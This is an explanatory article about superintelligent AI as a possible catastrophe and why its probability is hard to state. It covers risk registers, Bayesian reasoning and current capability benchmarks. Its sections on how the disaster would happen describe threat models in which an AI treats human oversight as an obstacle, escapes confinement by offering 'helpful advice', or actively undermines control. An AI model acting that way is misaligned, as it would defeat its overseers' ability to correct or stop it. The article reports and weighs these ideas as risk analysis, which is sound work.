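# Superintelligent AI as a future disaster, and the problem of giving it a probability

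## What is superintelligence, and what kind of disaster is meant?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all fields of interest. No publicly known system fits that description, but researchers who study possible causes of human extinction discuss it alongside nuclear war and engineered pathogens. Organizations that keep lists of risks tend to mark it as speculative. Whether anyone can put a probability on a superintelligence disaster depends first on what "superintelligence" and "disaster" mean, and people often use both terms loosely.

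The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) described an intellect that would far outdo the cleverest people at almost everything, from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as quoted in AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?*, describes one that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The 1998 definition leaves open how a superintelligence would be built (for example, as a digital computer, a network of computers or even cultured brain tissue) and whether it would be conscious. A human with enough technological enhancement could qualify too, though in debates about AI risk the word nearly always means a machine. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no single person can,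 but Bostrom excluded them because they are not intellects and because they do much worse than a person in many fields, such as holding a real-time conversation.

The phrase "virtually all" rules out systems that excel at only one thing. A chess program can beat every human alive and still be useless at everything else, so it is superhuman at chess but not superintelligent. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is closer to superintelligence. It means AI that does most intellectual work about as well as a skilled human, although some definitions set the bar much higher than others. A superintelligence would be far more capable than people, not roughly equal to them.

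### Where the idea comes from

The core argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good, and the philosopher David Chalmers builds on it in *The Singularity*. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, and Good called the resulting runaway process an "intelligence explosion". He was hopeful about it, writing that human survival depends on building such a machine early, provided it is docile enough to tell people how to control it. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge focused on that condition. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) predicted that the human era would end soon after superhuman intelligence arrived,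 and he named physical extinction as one possible outcome. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) included the subject in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an academic survey of disasters with contributions from 25 experts. Its chapter on AI, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), appeared alongside chapters on pandemics, climate change and nuclear war. Baum (2009), who reviewed the book for a risk-analysis journal, still called AI an "exotic" risk without strong institutional research support. Bostrom's 2014 book set out the argument more fully than earlier work, and Brundage (2015) judged it markedly clearer and more rigorous.

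Good's argument starts from a machine already far above people, so it does not by itself show that a machine merely level with people would lead to one far above them. Vinge thought there was "little doubt" that it would, and shortly. But a machine exactly as good as a human engineer gives its makers, at first, only one more engineer. They could make many copies of it or run it faster. Vinge called a human-equivalent mind running at high speed "weak superhumanity". He suspected that "strong superhumanity" would be something different, and suggested that a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years might never arrive at a single human insight.

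### How the disaster would happen

The feared event begins when developers build a system more capable than the people who oversee it. Capability matters because it let humans dominate Earth. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, attributes that dominance to human brains, since human muscles and teeth are unexceptional. Vinge wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

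Next, the system's goals differ from those of its overseers, which does not require it to hate people. The Singularity Institute, a research group since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, located the danger in indifference. People need scarce resources to live, and a machine pursuing some other end could compete for them. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of possible extinction causes, gives the example of a system that treats human oversight as an obstacle and then alters the Earth's environment on a large scale, without regard to whether anybody survives.

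Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and regaining it is very difficult or impossible. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, had proposed confining the machine with rules or physical barriers so that people could examine what it produced and use the results safely. Vinge thought this could not work. He asked his readers to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about half a minute of the masters' time, and sooner or later the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free. He also argued that any rules strict enough to be safe would leave the machine less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour building the unrestricted one.

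The prison story is less conclusive than it sounds, because it assumes that the prisoner wants to get out, which repeats the previous step, and that the masters act on what they hear. The point about competition is harder to dismiss, because it depends on rivalry between developers and does not require the machine to be cunning.

Finally, the harm becomes permanent before people can stop it. Extinction is the clearest case, but the harm would also be permanent if humanity survived and could never regain control of its own affairs.

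People dispute every one of these steps. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that such machines will have no drive to preserve themselves unless somebody programs one in, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that many research leaders consider an extinction outcome highly unlikely. The disaster also requires every step to happen. If overseers notice early that a system is pursuing the wrong goal, and can still switch it off, the result is at most a bad accident.

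Misuse is a second route. People who remain in control of such a system could still cause a catastrophe by using it to wage war or design weapons.

### How bad is a catastrophe?

A hazard is a process or event that can cause harm, such as an earthquake or a pathogen. Superintelligence would be a hazard in this sense, but how much harm it would cause is a separate question. Two thresholds of harm come up often.

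A global catastrophe is serious damage to human well-being across the world. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that the term has no precise, agreed definition, but Bostrom and Cirkovic offered a rough minimum, which Baum reports as about 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second part of that definition goes back to Bostrom's paper *Existential Risks*, where the test is whether humanity could eventually recover. A conventional world war, or a Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade, would be horrible but would not be an existential catastrophe.

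Extinction alone is a poor definition of the disaster, because extinction would be catastrophic only if it came early. As the philosopher Hilary Greaves observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out at some point whatever happens, if only because the universe will eventually run down.

The 1918 influenza pandemic shows how far apart the two thresholds are. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, it killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, which is well over 10 million people. Humanity recovered, so an AI disaster of the same size would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Every existential catastrophe is also a global one, so an existential catastrophe can't be more probable than a global one, and it could be much less probable. A percentage quoted for "catastrophe" is therefore ambiguous unless the person quoting it says which kind they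 mean.

### What the percentage would mean

Probability has two common meanings, and only one of them is straightforwardly available for superintelligence.

The first is frequency, or how often something happens. The Toba supervolcano erupted about 74,000 years ago, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that eruptions on that scale happen once every 60,000 to 6 million years. The chance in any given year is therefore between 1 in 6 million and 1 in 60,000. That range is wide, but it is based on past eruptions. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there are no past cases to count.

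The other meaning is degree of belief. In this sense, a probability is called subjective, and it is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly someone expects an event. Good worked in this tradition, called Bayesian after the eighteenth-century minister Thomas Bayes. A Bayesian starts with a prior, the probability assigned before seeing the evidence, and updates it by a fixed rule. If a finding is three times as likely when a claim is true as when it is false, the rule is to multiply the odds of the claim by three. Someone who began at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, moves to 3 to 1, which is 75%. Someone who began at 10%, or 1 to 9, moves to 3 to 9, which is 25%. Both reasoned correctly from the same finding, but they still disagree widely because their priors were so different.

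Evidence cannot change a prior of exactly zero, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. According to a Gizmodo article, Good did not believe in God but gave God's existence a small positive probability so that he could still learn from evidence if any appeared.

Uncertainty also comes in two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world, as with the next roll of a fair die, which no amount of research will reveal. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. The Toba estimate contains both. The year of the next such eruption is, for practical purposes, a matter of chance. The hundredfold spread in the estimated rate reflects how little geologists can tell from the traces, and more research can narrow it.

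Much of the uncertainty about superintelligence is epistemic. In a 1998 paper, for example, Bostrom estimated that a machine would need to perform roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second to match a human brain. He multiplied the brain's neurons (about 10¹¹) by the connections on each (about 5,000), the signals per connection per second (about 100) and the information in each signal (about 5 bits). The roboticist Hans Moravec had scaled up from the computing power needed to copy the work of the retina, and got 10¹⁴. The estimates differ by a factor of a thousand because of limited knowledge about the brain, not because its capacity is a matter of chance. Bostrom assumed that computers would double in speed every 12 to 18 months, so supercomputers would be fast enough between 2004 and 2008 on the lower estimate, or between 2015 and 2024 on the higher one. These estimates covered only the hardware,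 and even that was open to wider disagreement. Vinge mentions scientists whose views on single neurons, if correct, would have left the machines of the early 1990s short by a factor of up to ten billion.

A percentage alone doesn't show any of this. "50%" is the right probability that a fair coin lands heads, but someone who has no idea may also say "50%".

### Four questions inside one number

Someone who asks for "the probability of a superintelligence disaster" could be asking any of these:

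1. Will anyone build superintelligence at all?
2. If so, by when?
3. If someone builds it, will it cause a catastrophe?
4. Will such a catastrophe happen by a given date?

Past forecasts show why whether superintelligence will arrive at all and when it will arrive are questions that need separate answers. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. His failed forecast is evidence that he misjudged the timing, but much weaker evidence that such a machine is impossible. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and Bostrom in 1998 made a case for the first third of the present century. Neither period has ended.

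The question about a catastrophe by a given date combines the others. A superintelligence has to exist before it can do harm, so for a date such as 2050:

P(catastrophe by 2050) = P(built by 2050) × P(catastrophe by 2050, if built by 2050)

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2050, and a 10% chance that it causes a catastrophe by then if they do. Her overall probability of such a catastrophe by 2050 is 5%. Ben thinks there is only a 10% chance that it gets built by 2050, but a 50% chance of catastrophe by then if it does, so his overall probability is also 5%. In a survey that recorded only the overall probability, they would appear to agree, because their fivefold difference about whether superintelligence will be built cancels out their fivefold difference about how dangerous it would be.

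Suppose a laboratory built a superintelligence tomorrow, and the news didn't change how dangerous Ana and Ben think a superintelligence would be. Ana's probability of disaster would rise from 5% to 10%, and Ben's from 5% to 50%.

Even one person can honestly give several probabilities, depending on the question. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will build superintelligence by 2050 and a 90% chance that someone will build it eventually. She also thinks it would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, whenever it was built. Then her probability of a catastrophe by 2050 is 5%, her probability of one ever happening is 9%, and her probability of one if someone builds superintelligence is 10%. A journalist could report any of the three as her estimate of the risk. Her probability of a disaster from AI in general might be higher still, because AI could make a war or a pathogen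 worse without being superintelligent.

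## Why do risk registers and surveys call it speculative?

The official lists of possible disasters from the United States, Britain and the United Nations give no probability for a catastrophe from advanced AI. Their compilers call the likelihood "deeply uncertain", move AI to a separate list without probabilities, or leave AI out, but they seldom use the word "speculative". These approaches overlap with the idea of a speculative risk, which is one whose cause does not yet exist or has never produced the harm in question, so that the case for it rests more on argument than on records. Compilers omit the probability for several reasons, some of which are unrelated to how likely the disaster is.

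### The American assessment

In 2022 the US Congress passed a law requiring an assessment of the risks that could wreck or end human civilization. The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA, the federal emergency agency, sought help from a research centre that the policy institute RAND runs for the department. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. It estimates likelihoods only "where feasible", according to RAND's page for the report.

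Estimating a probability was feasible for asteroids. Willis and colleagues expect an object about 30 metres across, which could devastate a city, to hit Earth roughly once every 100 years. They expect one about 300 metres across, which could devastate a country, about every 100,000 years, and one about 3 kilometres across, which could cause devastation worldwide, about every 10 million years. A supereruption, the largest class of volcanic eruption, has a yearly probability of 6.7 × 10⁻⁵, which means about one every 15,000 years. In any given year, a supereruption is therefore several hundred times more likely than the impact of a 3-kilometre asteroid. Researchers can check these figures against the geological record and, for asteroids, against telescope observations.

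Willis and colleagues generally chose not to focus on probabilities, and their AI entry has no probability estimate. They call the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and say it depends on decisions people make about the safety and use of AI systems. They found little empirical evidence about either the likelihood or the consequences, and little rigorous modelling to use in its place. They also could not tell with any confidence how much the risk would change over the next decade.

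The probability of nuclear war is also uncertain. Estimates for this century run from negligible to more than 80%, and the risk, like that from AI, depends on what people decide. But the consequences of nuclear war are better understood, because physicists know what a nuclear weapon does to a city, while nobody has seen an AI system disempower humanity.

The AI entry also combines different kinds of harm. AI could make nuclear war, pandemics or climate change worse, and it could also destabilize governments, economies and infrastructure, or leave humans without power over their own affairs. Willis and colleagues do separate these in a chart that compares hazards by the geographic extent of their consequences and the quality of the evidence. One oval is for "AI's effects on existing risks" and another is for "unaligned artificial general intelligence", meaning AGI whose goals conflict with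 human intentions. The separation is useful because good evidence that AI helps criminals break into computers would be very little help in judging whether an AGI would pursue goals of its own. The chart is qualitative, though, and the ovals reflect the researchers' judgement of how the hazards compare.

In their summary tables, Willis and colleagues apply the word "speculative" to proposals for stopping supervolcanoes, not to AI. Their assessment of AI is in one respect more discouraging, because AI is the only hazard for which they could not suggest some way to respond and recover, such as evacuating people or stockpiling food. They called response and recovery "not applicable, given the uncertainty about potential pathways and outcomes". It is much harder to prepare for an emergency that nobody can describe than for one whose probability is unknown, since planners can store food without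 knowing how likely a war is.

### Acute and chronic risks in Britain

The British government rates the likelihood and impact of some risks, but AI is not among them. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) defines acute risks as discrete events that need an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. Each gets an impact score from 1 to 5 and a likelihood band, from below 0.2% to above 25%. The band covers the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, and the next two for deliberate attacks. For example, a pandemic from a pathogen not yet known has a likelihood of 5–25% and a catastrophic impact.

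Chronic risks weaken the economy, security or way of life over many years. The UK Government's examples are climate change, antimicrobial resistance and AI. It covers 26 of these risks in a separate publication, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, released in July 2025. Officials judged that traditional probability assessments work less well for problems this systemic and long-lasting, so they used workshops and scenarios. The AI chapter covers biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, job losses, cyber attacks and an arms race between countries. It gives no likelihood and does not mention loss of control.

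The government treats chronic risks separately because of their timing, not because they are speculative. Climate change and antimicrobial resistance, both classed as chronic, are well under way, so it makes little sense to ask whether climate change will "happen" in the next five years.

But an AI disaster could be sudden. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. Gradual loss of control, in which people hand over more and more decisions until they can't take them back, fits the chronic list well. Sudden loss of control looks much more like an acute risk, since it would be a discrete event requiring an emergency response.

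In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next National Risk Register would include such scenarios. In the written answer *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied that the government keeps all risks under review, that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the science department has its own AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios. He did not say whether the next National Risk Register would include them or how likely they are.

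Other ministers have been similarly careful. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Baroness Lloyd (2025) answered a question about AGI and superintelligence by acknowledging "considerable debate and uncertainty", but said that the government must take the possibility seriously. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) said that many experts take loss of control seriously.

The new register came out on 14 July 2026. According to Defence Online (2026), it has seven new risks, including interference in democratic processes and cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems. The UK Government's guide does not name loss of control of AI among the additions it describes or the country's most significant risks. It still lists AI as a chronic risk and notes that AI can make cyber attacks faster and easier to launch.

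Many changes in the register follow something that has already gone wrong. A new entry for "digital resilience failure" draws on the global IT outage of July 2024. The entry on power cuts now includes lessons from the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. The entry on cyber attacks against water infrastructure reflects reported attacks on that sector, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives such an attack a likelihood of 5–25%.

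Learning from past incidents is sensible when planners are few, but it works badly for a hazard whose first serious incident might leave nobody to learn from it. Officials also plan around a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which leaves out highly unlikely extremes. Even if they added loss of control of AI to a register, the entry might well describe something far short of human extinction.

### The United Nations list and some others

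The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council keep a standard list of hazards so that governments can use the same names and definitions. UNDRR's *Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs)* (2025) lists 281 hazards. The entries in PreventionWeb's *2025 Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs) online reference* (2025) range from avalanches to Zika virus. Fifty are technological, including malware, phishing and cyberbullying, but none of the fifty is for AI.

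The list's entry criteria partly explain this. The UNDRR and International Science Council's *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025) says that a hazard must be able to affect a community, be measurable in space and time, and have ways both to prevent it and to respond to it. Superintelligence could clearly affect a community, but the measurement criterion is much harder to meet. A hydrologist can say which streets a flood covered and for how many days, but nobody can give even a rough extent or duration for a superintelligence disaster.

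The list also leaves out complex human activities and "underlying disaster risk drivers", such as climate change. Hardly anyone would conclude from this that climate change is imaginary, and AI's absence is likewise not a finding that AI is safe.

The chemists who revised the list paid particular attention to the scale and frequency of past events. Ammonium nitrate got its own profile because it has caused so many large explosions, while phosphine, a toxic gas whose accidents tend to be much smaller, did not get one. A hazard with no accidents at all would be even less likely to get a profile under that approach, though the UNDRR and International Science Council recommend looking harder for emerging hazards in future reviews.

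Lists that focus on the worst disasters give AI more attention. *12 Risks That Threaten Human Civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015), a study for the Global Challenges Foundation in Sweden, classed AI as an "emerging" risk, together with synthetic biology and nanotechnology, and separately from "current" risks such as nuclear war and "exogenic" ones such as asteroids. A survey of such reports by the World Academy of Art and Science puts climate change and biodiversity collapse first among the risks in the foundation's 2026 report.

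Some descriptions come closer to "speculative". ASIS International, an association of security professionals, called loss of control "hypothesized" in its summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The House of Lords Library called superintelligent AI "hypothetical" in a briefing for a debate in January 2026. Superintelligence is hypothetical because nobody has built it, whereas loss of control is hypothesized because people expect it to follow from what AI systems might do. Loss of control would not necessarily require superintelligence, since a much less capable system could also escape control if its owners had connected it to enough important machinery.

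### What makes a risk speculative?

Four reasons for caution recur in these lists: superintelligent AI does not exist, such a disaster has never happened, experts disagree about how it would happen, and there are no loss data. Loss data are records of deaths and costs that would help someone estimate the size of the next event. One way to test these reasons is to apply them to dangers that people now take seriously.

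| | Superintelligence disaster | Engineered pandemic | Nuclear war, as seen in 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the cause exist? | No | Partly: pathogens exist, and so do tools for altering them | No |
| Has the harm happened? | No | No, but natural pandemics have | No |
| Do experts agree on a mechanism? | No | Yes, in outline | Largely, among the few physicists who had worked on it |
| Are there loss data? | No | Only from natural pandemics | No |

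An engineered pandemic looks less speculative than a superintelligence disaster mainly because researchers can draw on evidence from natural pandemics. Willis and colleagues found strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase but little evidence for assessing pandemics caused by a laboratory accident or a deliberately engineered pathogen. Even so, epidemiologists know how diseases spread and can work from the death tolls of past pandemics.

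British officials likewise rely on similar past events when they put "disease X", by definition a pathogen that nobody has identified, at 5–25%. They can do this because pandemics in general have a long history. Superintelligence has no obvious set of similar past events, and people disagree about what it most resembles.

All four reasons for caution applied in full to nuclear weapons before 1945, when there was no comparable history to draw on. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, but in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford still dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine".

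Then, at the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. By March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, had calculated that about a kilogram of the rare isotope uranium-235 might be enough for a bomb. Their estimate was much too low (the Hiroshima bomb held about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium), but they were right that an aircraft could carry such a bomb. In 1940 there was still no bomb, no past event and no loss data. But there was now a known mechanism, which had been missing in 1933, and the British government began to take the weapon seriously because of it.

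People remember the warnings that came true, so it would be easy to draw too much from this example. In 1942 another physicist, Edward Teller, suggested that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. That danger also had no existing cause, no past event and no loss data. His colleague Hans Bethe did the calculations and correctly concluded that it would not happen. Three of the four reasons for caution therefore applied equally to a working bomb and to the atmospheric fire. The physicists could tell the two apart because they had a mechanism and measurements they could use to calculate its effects.

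The case that superintelligence could cause a disaster is weak on how it would happen. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, discussion of AI risk often lacks "concrete causal pathways mapping hazard to harm". The paper tries to provide some through step-by-step accounts of six risks.

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, as summarized by the House of Lords Library, separates passive from active loss of control. In the passive kind, people stop supervising AI systems properly, perhaps because the systems make decisions too fast to follow or because competitors who supervise less are winning. In the active kind, the systems undermine control, either because somebody designed them to or because their goals conflict with what people intended.

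The proposed mechanisms, some of them quite detailed, lack the kind of input that Frisch and Peierls had from laboratory work on how neutrons behave in uranium. Nobody has a comparable figure for how readily a superintelligent machine would escape its overseers, and experiments on weaker systems can supply one only if the results carry over to much stronger ones.

The claim that the harm has never happened also depends on how much harm counts. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" does some damage but falls below the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though not impossible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is as severe as possible and permanent. Deviations could build up a record for researchers to study, but nobody would be left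 to record a strict loss of control that caused human extinction. The same is true of every cause of human extinction, including asteroids, so the lack of a past event can't by itself make a risk speculative.

### Speculative does not mean improbable

Calling a risk speculative describes the evidence for it, not its probability. The impact of a 3-kilometre asteroid is improbable, with a yearly chance of about 1 in 10 million, but it isn't speculative because the evidence is solid. The evidence on superintelligence is poor, and the probability of disaster could be high or low.

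Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) gave AI a much more serious rating than asteroids, although the evidence on asteroids is some of the best for any hazard and the evidence on AI is some of the worst. In *Global catastrophic and existential risks communication scale*, they proposed a six-colour scale modelled on the one astronomers use to communicate the danger from asteroids. The colours reflect the probability of a disaster over the next century, where an estimate exists, adjusted for severity and other factors. They rated asteroids green; supervolcanoes, natural pandemics and global warming yellow; nuclear war and synthetic biology orange; and AI red. The red rating is only their judgement and has all the weaknesses of the estimates behind it, but there is no contradiction in rating a hazard as serious when the evidence on it is poor.

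Britain's lowest probability band covers anything below 0.2%, so a low probability alone would not force officials to leave the AI entry blank.

The lack of superintelligence disasters so far is no evidence that superintelligence is safe, because nobody has built one. Suppose Ana thinks that a superintelligence would almost certainly be harmless, and Ben thinks that it would almost certainly be fatal. Both expected to see no such disasters before one was built. Under the rule for updating on evidence, an observation that is equally likely under both views multiplies the odds by one, which leaves them unchanged. A lack of disasters is evidence of safety only if the hazard has been present. Earth has been exposed to asteroids for billions of years, so the long gaps between large impacts are informative.

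It is also a mistake to treat a missing probability as a high one. Anyone can invent a danger that no records contradict, and most such inventions deserve very little attention. Calling the risk speculative is fair as a warning that any percentage has little data behind it, but misleading if readers conclude that they can ignore the risk.

### Does the subject distract from present harms?

Some critics think the attention paid to superintelligence does harm. In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, partly because humans might lose control. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and their colleagues Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied in a statement that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and passed over harms that were already happening. These included exploiting workers, taking people's data,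 spreading synthetic media and concentrating power in a few companies.

Part of this criticism is a prediction that worrying about extinction will make people worry less about everything else. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of immediate harms or as a benefit. The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants remained much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

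That result is evidence against a simple version of the complaint. It doesn't settle the harder version, which concerns money and officials' time. A person can take on a new worry without worrying less about other things, but a ministry that funds one project has less to spend on another. Narayan told Parliament that the Alignment Project, a funding consortium, will distribute up to £27 million for research on making AI systems pursue the goals people give them without harmful behaviour. A critic could reasonably ask what the same sum would have done for people whom a biased algorithm had turned down for a job.

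The usual reply is that the two kinds of harm overlap. Keeping AI systems to their intended goals would be useful even if nobody ever built a superintelligence, because today's systems also do things their makers did not intend. This argument is persuasive for research on oversight and testing, but less so for work that makes sense only if superintelligence is coming. On that work, the critics and their opponents really do disagree about how likely superintelligence is.

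The official risk lists, at least, show little sign that superintelligent AI is distracting attention from present harms. The AI chapter of the British *Chronic Risks Analysis* is mostly about present harms and leaves out superintelligence.

### Governments take up the word

Governments have recently begun to use the word "superintelligence" in agreements. In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Its terms, as reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026), are internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these requires anyone to state, or agree on, the probability of a disaster.

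A few days earlier, the United States had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, along with a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese government's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

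## How close are today's AI systems to superintelligence?

As of December 2026, no publicly known AI system is superintelligent. How close today's systems seem depends on the kind of work. AI systems can solve mathematical problems that most mathematicians can't, and AI companies use them to speed up their own research. But these systems still do worse than people at work that needs judgement, such as deciding which research question is worth asking.

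### How long a task can an AI system finish?

METR, a California non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can finish. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Length means how long the task typically takes people, so a model with a one-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a task that takes a person an hour.

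Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method. METR times people doing the tasks, most of which involve software or research. Each model attempts each task about eight times. METR then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the time people took, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Horizons have grown quickly. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, reports that horizons at an 80% success rate rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to about 4 hours in early 2026, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. At a 50% success rate, METR could say only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours. METR's running chart of the results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

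These estimates are unreliable because METR can find the task length at which a model fails half the time only if it has tasks that the model often fails. As models came to succeed at nearly every task in the set, the estimates depended more on how analysts fitted the curve. METR (2026) reported in March that fixing one modelling mistake had cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of older models by less. Longer tasks would help, but timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of specialist work.

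METR published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish, measured by how long they take a person, is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold in a year, from one working week to about ten.

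A 50% success rate is poor by professional standards, though. A simplified version of METR's curve shows how much this matters. If *h* is a model's 50% horizon and *t* is the length of a task, then:

P(success) = h / (h + t)

A model has a 50% chance of completing a task as long as its horizon and an 80% chance of completing one a quarter as long. This roughly fits the figures for Mythos Preview, which are 16 hours at 50% and 4 hours at 80%. If the pattern held, a model with a 40-hour horizon would be 80% reliable on tasks of up to 10 hours, but 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 24 minutes.

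Horizons also vary with the kind of task. METR (2026) noted in January that horizons were fairly similar for software and mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by viewing its screen, partly because the models are poor at interpreting images. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a model from 2025, had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

### Puzzles and mathematics

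ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of interactive puzzles without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the puzzles, but the best AI model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7%.

Astra got that score on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It scored 99.9% the same day on another harness, which had features OpenAI designed to help the model manage what it remembers. Either score may be fair, depending on the purpose, but the difference comes from the software around the model. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

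FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. By September 2026 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems, and it then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The news site QbitAI reported that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer separate the best models from one another. A school arithmetic test has the same limit for adults, because an accountant and a great mathematician could both get full marks.

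Unsolved problems don't have this ceiling. In late November, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He wrote that Anthropic later used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. If mathematicians confirm that the proof is correct and proves the right statement, it will be much stronger evidence of superhuman mathematics than any test score. However, it would be evidence only about mathematics, and a person took part in the work.

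These scores can show that one model did better than another on a test, but not how far either is from superintelligence. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) explains that one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but nobody has a scale on which one more point always means the same gain in AI ability. A score of 62.7% therefore doesn't mean that a model is nearly two thirds of the way to superintelligence.

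### How much AI research does AI do?

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on machines that can design better machines, so AI research matters more here than most other work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its successor without human intervention. AI companies have not reported that, but they have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does.

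AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of actions such as writing code and running it, complete a growing share of research tasks at OpenAI on their own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of a model, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

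OpenAI's specialists credited humans with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). But some staff said they had developed solutions jointly with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. The success rates are also hard to compare over time, because researchers may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved.

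Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The ratings came from the company's own models. Anthropic had also found that its rate of progress had not doubled in a sustained way, but newer evidence has made that finding doubtful.

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Using Anthropic's own index of test scores, METR got a figure of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published shortly before, because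 METR included models that the company had not released.

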